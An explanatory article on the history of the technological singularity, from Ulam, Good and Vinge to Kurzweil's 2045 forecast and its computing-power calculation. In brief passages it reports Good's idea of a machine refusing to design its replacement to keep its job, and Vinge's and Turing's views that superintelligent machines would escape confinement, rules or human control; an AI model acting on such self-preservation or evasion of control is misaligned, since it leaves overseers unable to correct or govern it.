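# Kurzweil's 2045 singularity prediction and the changing meaning of "singularity"

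## What "singularity" meant before Kurzweil, 1958 to 1993

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, transforms human life beyond recognition. The American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of it in 2005, when he predicted that human and machine intelligence would merge in 2045. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had put the word into print in 1958. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described, under another name, the feedback loop that many people now associate with it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, named the singularity in 1983 and wrote the best-known essay about it in 1993. The three men described different events, though later writers tend to quote them side by side as if they had agreed. Part of the confusion comes from the word's origins in mathematics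 and physics.

### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no value or grows without limit. A simple example is 1/x. At x = 0.1 it equals 10, at x = 0.001 it equals 1,000, and at x = 0 it has no value. It has a finite value everywhere else. When such a formula describes something in the world, an infinite result nearly always means that someone has applied the formula outside the range in which it holds.

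Physicists use "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density. Popular accounts often confuse this centre with the event horizon, the boundary around it from inside which light cannot escape. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, distinguishes the two in its account of the metaphor and quotes Stephen Hawking on the centre, where "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". Ordinary physics still works at the horizon. A traveller falling into a large enough black hole would cross it without noticing, although people outside would lose sight of her for good. People who say that nobody can see past the technological singularity are therefore, strictly, describing a horizon, which limits what one can see from a given position, rather than a singularity, where a theory fails.

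### Exponential growth and growth with a date

Writers on the singularity also often discuss growth curves. If a quantity x grows in proportion to its size, so that dx/dt = kx, it follows the exponential curve x = x₀e^(kt) and doubles every (ln 2)/k years. An exponential can become enormous, but its value is finite on every date. No date on the curve is special either, since any two stretches of equal length have the same shape after rescaling.

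If growth speeds up more steeply with size, so that dx/dt = kx², dividing by x² and integrating gives 1/x = k(T − t), so x = 1/(k(T − t)), where the starting value fixes the constant T. As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and x grows without limit, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. x doubles each time the time left until T halves. If the first doubling takes fifty years, the next takes twenty-five and the one after that twelve and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century.

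Here are the two laws side by side, both starting at 1 and both growing at first by 1% a year:

| Years elapsed | dx/dt = kx | dx/dt = kx² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | infinite |

For the first quarter of the century, noisy data would hardly distinguish them. Any power of x above 1, not just the square, produces an infinity in a finite time.

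### Doomsday on a Friday

The most famous real attempt to fit such a curve appeared in *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot wanted to describe the growth of the human population. For most species, they reasoned, crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and attract predators. People can talk and cooperate, so a larger population might instead be better at keeping its members alive, and growth per head would then rise with numbers. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best fit by least squares:

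N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year and N the number of people. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* gives the underlying law as dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with a best value for k of about 1, which makes it almost exactly the squared law in the table. The famous date comes from the decimal part of the predicted year, 2026.87. Multiplying 0.87 by 365 gives 317.55, and the 317th day of 2026 is Friday, 13 November. The stated error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day means little, and von Foerster apparently did not take it seriously either. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that he did not expect an infinite human race and was using the equation to get attention.

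The formula fit past population figures well and kept predicting well for some decades. It gives 2.79 billion people for the start of 1960 and 5.64 billion for the start of 1994, and Willms notes that the real population was still ahead of the formula at that later date, halfway to its 2026 doomsday. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby keeps a list of the follow-up papers, which include "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), judges that the formula beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says the real population diverged from the formula in about 1993, while Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* plots the curve against the data and puts the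 divergence around 2000.

World population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion, according to TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*. The formula gave that figure for 2004. For 1 January 2026 it gives 205 billion, and for the day before it reaches infinity, some 60 trillion, or one person for every two square metres of land. Since mid-November it has given no population figure, because it requires raising a negative number to the power of 0.99.

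The formula failed because it needed population growth to keep accelerating, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3% in 1994 and 10% by the end of 2016. The real rate peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in the UA.News piece. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the most convincing explanation. The population had been growing because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because people were choosing to have more of them. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer, and contraception and city life also reduced births. Physics of Risk attributes the failure to the model's omission of finite resources. That seems less persuasive, because food shortages would have shortened lives, but people lived longer while births fell. The birth rate is now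 slightly under half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed halving it, though they imagined that someone would have to design a control mechanism to do so. United Nations projections, reported by Origo, have the population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084.

UA.News and Origo both describe the curve as exponential, which is the confusion the table is meant to prevent. Exponential growth from the formula's own population and growth rate for 1960 would give 7.5 billion people in November 2026, which is not far from the truth. The formula reaches infinity only because it assumes that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Anyone who fits a finite-time singularity to real data is in effect predicting that the law will break before the singularity date, and the fit doesn't show when.

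### Ulam's sentence about von Neumann

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology two years before the doomsday paper, without a formula. It appears in *John von Neumann* (1958), the obituary Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society after his friend of twenty-five years died in February 1957. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-born mathematician who founded game theory and helped design the first electronic computers. Ulam quotes him directly on the possibility that humanity will one day lose interest in abstract science. In the next sentence, which is not marked as a quotation, Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

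That sentence is the only evidence. Ulam doesn't date the conversation, explain the acceleration, or mention thinking machines, and he doesn't make clear which of the two men came up with the word. Later authors, including Kurzweil, nevertheless print the phrase as von Neumann's own. In his 1993 essay, Vinge correctly introduces the passage as Ulam's paraphrase, but a few lines later he writes that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity".

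In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function neither settles down nor climbs steadily towards infinity but comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. (The function e^(1/z) of a complex variable does this around z = 0.) Both men knew the term. If Ulam meant it technically, he was describing a history that stops following any pattern, rather than a quantity going to infinity. But "essential" is also an ordinary English word, and one sentence isn't enough to tell which sense he meant.

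It is unclear how much weight the remark deserves as a forecast, because von Neumann's record was mixed. Ulam reports that his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were mostly right to an amazing degree. After the war, Ulam adds, von Neumann wrongly thought a new calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good supplied the cause that Ulam's sentence lacks. He had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, and Turing had already made part of the argument. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about machine intelligence, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Muehlhauser dates the first version of Good's argument to 1959.

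In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought one could probably then build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good wrote that science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than ever before. His guess for the date was 1978.

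The version that everyone quotes is shorter and more abstract. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argues as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
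4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* calls this a "simple and elegant proof". The argument is elegant, but it isn't a proof. Steps 1 to 3 follow from the definition, but step 4 also requires each generation of machines to improve enough to keep the process going. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability, the second half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on, every machine is better than the one before it, as Good requires, but the total gain never exceeds two units. If each redesign instead improves ability by the same percentage in the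 same time, the growth is exponential. A finite-time singularity requires the percentage to rise or the time to shrink. Good didn't specify a growth law, and "explosion" is compatible with more than one.

Good also needed a reason to think that anyone would ever get to step 1, and the one he gave was economic. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with an average mind would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He also considered the possibility that a machine would refuse to design its replacement for fear of losing its job, and suggested that it could instead improve itself piecemeal by acquiring new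 equipment.

People now use other terms for Good's ideas. His ultraintelligent machine is a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. The loop in step 4 is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds more capable successors with little or no human direction. Bowden's pointless machine, which merely equals a person, is roughly what people call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary widely. In these terms, Good's doubling of the budget is a claim that the step from AGI to superintelligence is short.

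The 1965 paper opens by saying that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine, a line that people who quote Good often leave out. He was less sure of the outcome than that line suggests. Someone had valued the economist Keynes at 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good proposed that the machine would be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, as the one for 1978 had. He did better on the method, expecting a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement and would handle language well. In 1962 he had proposed that people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if "nearly perfect mechanical translation" became possible.

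### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, wrote science fiction that tried to extrapolate technology honestly, and his extrapolations kept leading to minds he could not write. He first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, as he recalled in an interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. He then wrote a short piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In it he compared the coming of greater intelligences to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and called the transition just as impenetrable. The comparison is to the singularity at a black hole's center, though the event horizon is what stops outsiders from seeing in. He wrote that an author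 who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

The full argument came ten years later, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
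- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers becomes so close that one may reasonably count the users as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve, and Vinge based his date on that trend. He wrote that people would have the means to create a superhuman mind within thirty years. Enthusiasts had already been making that claim for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. That range, which has four years left, covers only the arrival of the superhuman mind. He expected "the human era" to end shortly after.

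In Vinge's account, what follows is partly Good's loop. Greater intelligence drives faster progress, which includes making still greater intelligences "on a still-shorter time scale". He supports this with an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that run such experiments at far higher speed would open a similar gap again. He calls the outcome an "exponential runaway", but the term is loose, because exponential growth has a constant doubling time and a process whose steps keep getting shorter is more like von Foerster's curve.

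He chose the word because this is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", not because of the runaway. He thought the best anyone can do beforehand is reason by analogy, and he warned that the easy analogies mislead. Most speculation about superintelligence pictures a human mind running very fast, which he called "weak superhumanity". He asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. He thought the real unknown was "strong superhumanity", which would differ from us in kind.

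Vinge also explained how he could be wrong. At a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence, most participants estimated that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which might leave the machines of the day ten orders of magnitude short. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, we might never see a singularity. The world would have very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work.

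### How the three claims come apart

Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's and Good's. He thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress, whereas his own singularity required superhuman minds. Without them, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Extremely rapid technological acceleration under purely human direction would therefore fit Ulam's sentence but would not be Vinge's singularity. In Vinge's view, Good had caught the essence of the runaway but missed its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge argued at some length that neither physical confinement nor built-in rules would hold it.

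Good's claim and Vinge's can also come apart in fact. Imagine a superhuman mind that cannot improve on its own design, or whose improvements shrink like the half-units and quarter-units above. Nobody could foresee what it would do, so Vinge's models would be useless, and yet there would be no explosion. The reverse case is harder to picture but not impossible. Good allowed for a docile machine, which would learn from its human instructor and then rapidly teach him in turn, and people with such a teacher might follow a good part of the explosion as it happened. (He did also write that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", so he can't have expected them to follow all of it.)

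The three claims also require different evidence. Testing Ulam's would require measuring the general pace of technical and social change. Testing Good's would require measuring how much of the design of new machines the machines themselves do, and whether the gain per generation shrinks. Vinge's is the hardest to test because forecasts often fail for ordinary reasons, so a failed forecast alone does not show that a greater intelligence is involved.

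None of the three writers defined the singularity as a joining of people with machines, though two of them considered the idea. Good expected "symbiotic" teams of people and computers to do the best intellectual work, but only until someone built the ultraintelligent machine. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier way to reach superhumanity than building it from nothing, and that the most extravagantly good outcome would be for humans to become their own successors.

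## What Kurzweil predicted for 2045

Kurzweil defined the singularity as a joining of people with machines, but he also used other definitions and acknowledged in 2001 that the word had no settled meaning. He was replying to Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality. In *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"*, Lanier (2001) asked whether technologists' optimism about hardware obscured a lack of real improvement in software. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil corrected the dates that Lanier had attributed to him. He wrote that $1,000 would buy enough computing hardware to emulate a human brain by 2020, and that the software would take until around 2030. He said the singularity "has divergent definitions", but "for our purposes here" he would take it as the time when nonbiological forms of intelligence "dominate purely biological forms", while being derived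 from them. He placed this after 2030, in "perhaps 2040 or 2050".

"Dominate" has to mean more than "exceed" here. In *The Singularity*, a talk he gave at the age of 53, Kurzweil estimated the computing capacity of the whole human race at 10²⁶ calculations per second (cps). Machines then had about a millionth of that. He expected them to match it around 2030 but allowed another ten or twenty years for dominance, and in his reply to Lanier he doesn't specify how large a lead that requires. This definition also doesn't mention a merger, so machines modelled on human brains could dominate a population in which nobody had an implant.

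### How the date settled on 2045

Kurzweil was an inventor who had concluded that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, so he began predicting when future technologies would become available. His work ranged from electronic synthesizers to early text recognition software and devices for the blind, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

His earlier forecasts spread the same events over a much longer period. Kurzweil (2000), in *Merging Human and Machine*, gives a timeline in which computers routinely pass apparently valid forms of the Turing test in 2029, so a judge conversing with a machine and a person cannot tell which is which. People still dispute that year whether machine intelligence equals human intelligence in all its diversity. The entry for 2099 is the first to describe "a strong trend toward a merger" and the end of any clear distinction between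 humans and computers. In 2005 he expected that distinction to vanish after the singularity, which he dated to 2045.

The two forecasts may not strictly conflict, because the timeline describes the world in 2099 and doesn't say when it got that way. In a 1999 interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, Kurzweil was already predicting that copying a person's mind into a computer would be routine by 2040. Still, "a strong trend toward" would be an odd way to describe a merger completed half a century earlier, so he probably moved its date earlier.

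In February 2002, Kurzweil and the philosopher Max More compared their dates for the singularity in a dialogue, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). More's best guess was "somewhere around the middle of the century", with a range from 2020 to 2100. Kurzweil estimated "around 2045" because he expected that biotechnology, nanotechnology, computing, the study of the brain and several other fields would all need until then to mature. Three years later he kept the date but justified it with a calculation of computing power.

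### Four descriptions from 2005

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, writes that the singularity "has many faces". Between the book and the questions and answers that Kurzweil wrote for *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes it in at least four ways:

- It is a period in which technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life.
- It is "the culmination of the merger" of biological thinking and existence with technology.
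- It is the point at which technical progress becomes so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". Unenhanced people are those without machine additions to their brains.
- It falls in 2045, and the nonbiological intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

An observer in 2045 could check the billionfold claim most directly by adding up the capacity of all the computing hardware made that year and dividing it by Kurzweil's figure for the human race. The result would measure intelligence only if cps does, and it would count idle hardware in full. Some people reject any such common scale. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) objects to the word "surpass", arguing that human intelligence is inseparable from a living body with needs and wants. If that is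 right, Kurzweil's ratio compares only quantities of computation. But even someone who thinks machines and people are comparable in many ways could doubt that a single number captures the comparison.

The merger would be easier to refute than to confirm. Doctors could establish whether anyone in 2045 has machinery in their brain that does a large share of their thinking. If nobody does, people have not merged with their technology in the ordinary sense. But Kurzweil also uses "human" in a looser sense. He writes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", because people will have designed them and based them on human brains. In that sense, a civilisation in which machines did nearly all the thinking, for people with no implants, might count as merged. No observation could settle whether it did, because the disagreement would be about what to call human.

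One could test whether unenhanced people can still follow technical progress by giving groups of specialists the year's main results and time to study them, then seeing whether they could explain how the new technology worked. The test would need groups because no single person could follow all of technology even in 2005. Kurzweil's accounts of what unenhanced people would experience don't agree. In the book, the changes appear to them to "rupture the fabric of human history". In his earlier talk, people who stay biological "really won't notice it", except that friendly machines will be looking after all their needs with a tiny fraction of their mental output. People might not notice changes they can't follow, but then they wouldn't see a rupture. Enhanced people apparently wouldn't see one either, since Kurzweil told More that the changes at any given time would always be comprehensible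 to someone, though that someone might be a superintelligence.

The irreversible transformation of human life is the hardest of the four to check. No agreed scale measures how deeply technology has changed people's lives, and someone in 1900, after the railway, the telegraph and electric light, could reasonably have said such a transformation had already happened. An observer in 2045 would also have to wait to see whether the changes were irreversible.

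The four descriptions need not come true together. Chip factories could reach the billionfold figure while brain implants remained a treatment for a few diseases. Or people could merge with machines slowly enough for everyone to follow.

### The road from 2005

Kurzweil expected three overlapping revolutions to lead to the singularity. He called them genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, or GNR. Genetics meant reprogramming the body's biology to cure disease and slow ageing. Nanotechnology meant building things at the molecular scale, including nanobots, robots the size of blood cells that could travel through the bloodstream. By robotics he meant chiefly "strong" AI, artificial intelligence at the human level, rather than machines with arms and legs. In 2005 he expected them to unfold as follows:

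| Date | What Kurzweil expected |
|---|---|
| Around 2010 | Supercomputers have the hardware capacity of a human brain |
| 2010s | The genetics revolution peaks, and medicine can overcome most major diseases |
| By 2020 | $1,000 buys the hardware capacity of a brain |
| Mid-2020s | Researchers have working models of every region of the brain |
| 2020s | Nanotechnology matures |
| By 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test |
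| 2030s | The nonbiological part of people's intelligence becomes the larger part |
| 2045 | The singularity |

Kurzweil expected the models of the brain to supply the software. He argued that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers had already modelled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected engineers to learn the brain's methods, especially for recognising patterns, and add them to existing AI techniques, rather than simply copy a particular brain into a supercomputer at that stage. A machine with those methods would quickly overtake people because it would also have the advantages of a computer. It would remember billions of facts exactly, pass a skill to another machine at once, and send signals at close to the speed of light, compared with about a hundred metres per second in a nerve.

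Kurzweil's next prediction depends on nanotechnology. Billions of nanobots would enter the brain through its capillaries and communicate with the neurons around them. He reasoned that the machine part of a person's intelligence would then at least double in power every year, while the biological part stayed the same. If the machine part began at 1% of the biological part's capacity and doubled yearly, it would overtake the biological part in the seventh year and be about 1,300 times as large after seventeen years. If both assumptions hold, the machine part must eventually overtake the biological part, and its starting share has little effect on when. However, the calculation applies to a person's intelligence only if the additions work as part of one mind, rather than as a separate, very fast computer inside her head.

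The 2045 date depends on very little of this. Genetics matters mainly because it would keep people alive until the other technologies arrived. If nanobots came decades late, the merger would be late too, but computing could still reach the billionfold figure on time.

Kurzweil places the sequence within a history of the universe in six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of that intelligence through the universe. Each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the one before it to create something new. The singularity begins with the fifth epoch. He supports the scheme with charts on which the gaps between major events shrink, from two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

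The year 2045 doesn't come from those charts. When the writer Kevin Drum extended one of them into the future, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006). The horizontal axis shows years before the present on a logarithmic scale, so it never reaches the present. Kurzweil wrote that the charts were meant only to show that change had accelerated.

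### Human-level AI comes first

Kurzweil's singularity has always been a later event than the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, which is what people often mean by the word. In the questions and answers, he first describes machines that match human intelligence within a quarter of a century and then far surpass it, nanobots throughout people's bodies and brains, and an "intimate merger" of humans and their technology. Asked whether that is the singularity, he replies, "No, that's just the precursor." The singularity comes when nonbiological intelligence, with access to its own design, improves itself in ever faster cycles until unenhanced people can no longer follow.

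This is Good's feedback loop, and it makes the usual summary, that people and machines will merge in 2045, slightly wrong. In the questions and answers, the merger is part of the precursor to the singularity. The book's word "culmination" is consistent with this if the merging begins in the 2020s or 2030s and is complete by the singularity.

Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029 and had made a public bet on it, administered by the Long Now Foundation, with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. But he told More that passing the test "does not represent the Singularity", because it would not immediately change human identity very deeply.

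Because of this distinction, Kurzweil's singularity comes sixteen years later than those of his predecessors. In the dialogue he expected machines to match biological intelligence and "very quickly" exceed it before 2030. That would meet Vinge's condition, the arrival of a greater-than-human mind, at the end of the range Vinge had given. In Vinge's sense of the word, then, Kurzweil predicted a singularity in about 2030, and his 2045 date refers to a much larger change.

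Kurzweil also thought people could say more about what follows the singularity than Vinge believed they could. He admitted that when he ended his first book with machine intelligence, in the 1980s, he had found it hard to see past that point. By 2005 he considered doing so "difficult, although not impossible", and compared it to how physicists draw conclusions about the inside of a black hole without having been there. His singularity is a horizon mainly for people who do not enhance themselves, since those who do would understand more as the changes came.

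### Fast growth that never becomes infinite

Kurzweil's curve never reaches infinity, despite the name "singularity". *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes the singularity as the nearly vertical stretch of an exponential, where technology only appears to grow at infinite speed. "There is no discontinuity, no rupture," he writes, and growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". He repeats the point twice in the first chapter of the 2005 book. He also claims that the rate of exponential growth is growing exponentially, but such a curve also has a finite value on every date.

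He had considered the alternative. More distinguished a singularity that is a "wall", past which nobody can say anything useful, from one that is a "surge", a very fast but continuous transition. Kurzweil took the wall to require infinite change, and he described an exchange with the roboticist Hans Moravec about whether the mathematics leads there. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Suppose that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so that dW/dt = V if one leaves out the constants. The result depends on how much power each addition to knowledge brings:

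- If V = W, as Kurzweil first assumed, both grow exponentially and stay finite.
- If V = e^W, as Moravec proposed, both become infinite at a definite date. His argument was that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. A better algorithm might halve the work, for instance, while a better circuit doubles the number of components in the same space.

Kurzweil and Moravec agreed that Kurzweil's assumption was too pessimistic and Moravec's too optimistic. Kurzweil then noticed that if spending on computing also rises with knowledge, total computing power grows as W². Apart from a constant, that gives dW/dt = W², the same law that made von Foerster's population curve go to infinity. Kurzweil remarked on "how easily the formulas can produce a mathematical singularity", but he found such an outcome hard to imagine and assumed that the formulas stop just short of it. His finite growth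 rates were therefore partly a choice, made because he thought it conservative, and his model of technology did not require them. The choice was sensible, given what happened to von Foerster's forecast.

The exponential curve Kurzweil chose has no point that marks a particular date. He often refers to the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive, but the knee's position depends on the scale of the graph and shifts when the graph covers a longer period. When the writer Kevin Kelly criticised the idea of a singularity on a smooth curve, Kurzweil agreed that the singularity "is not a discrete event". He said the metaphor referred to a black hole's event horizon, where densities are finite, and that infinity was irrelevant.

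His defence was that the same rate of growth matters more at some levels than at others. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the internet went from 10 million to 80 million just as fast, and it changed the world. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks smooth growth can't have dramatic effects. It also means the shape of the curve can't determine the date, because someone has to decide what level counts as a singularity. Kurzweil chose a billion times all human intelligence.

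AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument, questions that choice. By Kurzweil's own estimates, the computing hardware made each year in the early 2030s would roughly equal the capacity of all living human brains. He says this would not be a profound enough expansion of intelligence to count as the singularity. AI Impacts finds it unclear why not, and suggests that the billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should surely have happened. That seems right, because a thousandfold or trillionfold threshold would have given a different year, and his only stated reason for choosing a billion is that a change of that size would be profound.

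## How Kurzweil calculated the date, and how the computing trend has run since

Kurzweil calculated the 2045 date from three inputs: how much computing a brain does, how much the world spends on computers in a year, and how much computing $1,000 buys after adjusting for inflation. He treated the first as roughly known and the second as easy to guess. The date depends almost entirely on the third, which is a measure of price-performance. He expected price-performance to keep rising, based on a thesis he calls the law of accelerating returns.

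### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. Engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous chips, so better computers speed up the development of their successors. His 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" presents this as a continuation of biological evolution, where the products of one stage also help create the next. He also argues that as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, which increases the rate of exponential growth itself.

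Kurzweil accepts that each method of building computers follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he argues that a new method takes over as the old one levels off, so overall growth stays exponential. He counted five methods up to 2001: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and expected three-dimensional circuits to take over.

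He also writes that the rate of progress in general doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see something like 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The calculation of 2045 doesn't use this figure, and progress in general, unlike computing, has no unit of measurement. In his questions and answers about the 2005 book, Kurzweil says that the power of information technologies doubles about every year, a factor of a thousand in ten years and a billion in thirty.

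### Growth that speeds up

Kurzweil based the claim about computing on 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 could buy over time. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line. By his figures, the speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He calls this double exponential growth.

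His model gets the same shape from the second feedback. Let W again be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and let the computing power that a fixed sum buys be proportional to W. If spending grows exponentially, as e^(at), then

dW/dt = c e^(at) W

and the solution is W = W₀ exp[(c/a)(e^(at) − 1)], an exponential inside an exponential. The essay prints a different solution, of the form (b^(ct))^(dt). That simplifies to b^(cdt²), whose growth rate rises in a straight line and not exponentially. The slip does no harm to the forecasts, because Kurzweil's dates follow from another formula, which he matched to the data:

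log₁₀(cps per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This one is a true double exponential. It gives the following values:

| Year | Cps that $1,000 buys | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 49 months |
| 1950 | about 1 | 27 months |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

So the forecast holds only if the pace of improvement in computing keeps rising from 2000 to 2045, rather than staying at its 2000 level.

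### One brain, then all of them

To turn these numbers into dates, Kurzweil needed a figure for the brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ cps. For the whole human race he multiplied that by ten billion people and got 2 × 10²⁶. Kurzweil then listed four milestones:

- $1,000 buys the capacity of one human brain around 2023.
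- One cent buys the capacity of one human brain around 2037.
- $1,000 buys the capacity of the whole human race around 2049.
- One cent buys the capacity of the whole human race around 2059.

The formula reproduces all four. (Elsewhere in the same essay he has personal computers matching the brain by around 2020, so his dates were loose by a few years even then.)

By 2005 Kurzweil had lowered his estimate of the brain's capacity to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he mentioned estimates a hundred times lower. He calls his own figure conservatively high. Most neurons in the cortex fire far less often than 200 times a second, so a count of actual signals would be lower. He also argued that the exact number hardly matters. This is largely true of exponential growth, because if computing doubles every year, an error of a factor of a hundred moves the date by less than seven years. With slower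 doubling, the same error moves it further. Vinge mentioned a minority at a workshop who thought hardware might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. A gap that large would delay the date by 33 years even with yearly doubling.

### The calculation of 2005

AI Impacts reconstructs the argument of *The Singularity Is Near* with page references. With the intermediate multiplications filled in, it goes like this:

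1. A brain performs about 10¹⁶ cps, and there are about 10¹⁰ people, so all human brains together perform about 10²⁶.
2. The world spent more than $10¹¹ a year on computing in 2005 and would spend $10¹² a year by 2030. That is a billion purchases of $1,000 each.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ cps. A year's new computers will then add up to 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps, as much as all living human brains.
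4. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps. A year's new computers will then add up to 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ cps, a billion times as much.
5. Kurzweil counts the event in the mid-2040s as the singularity, but not the one in the early 2030s.

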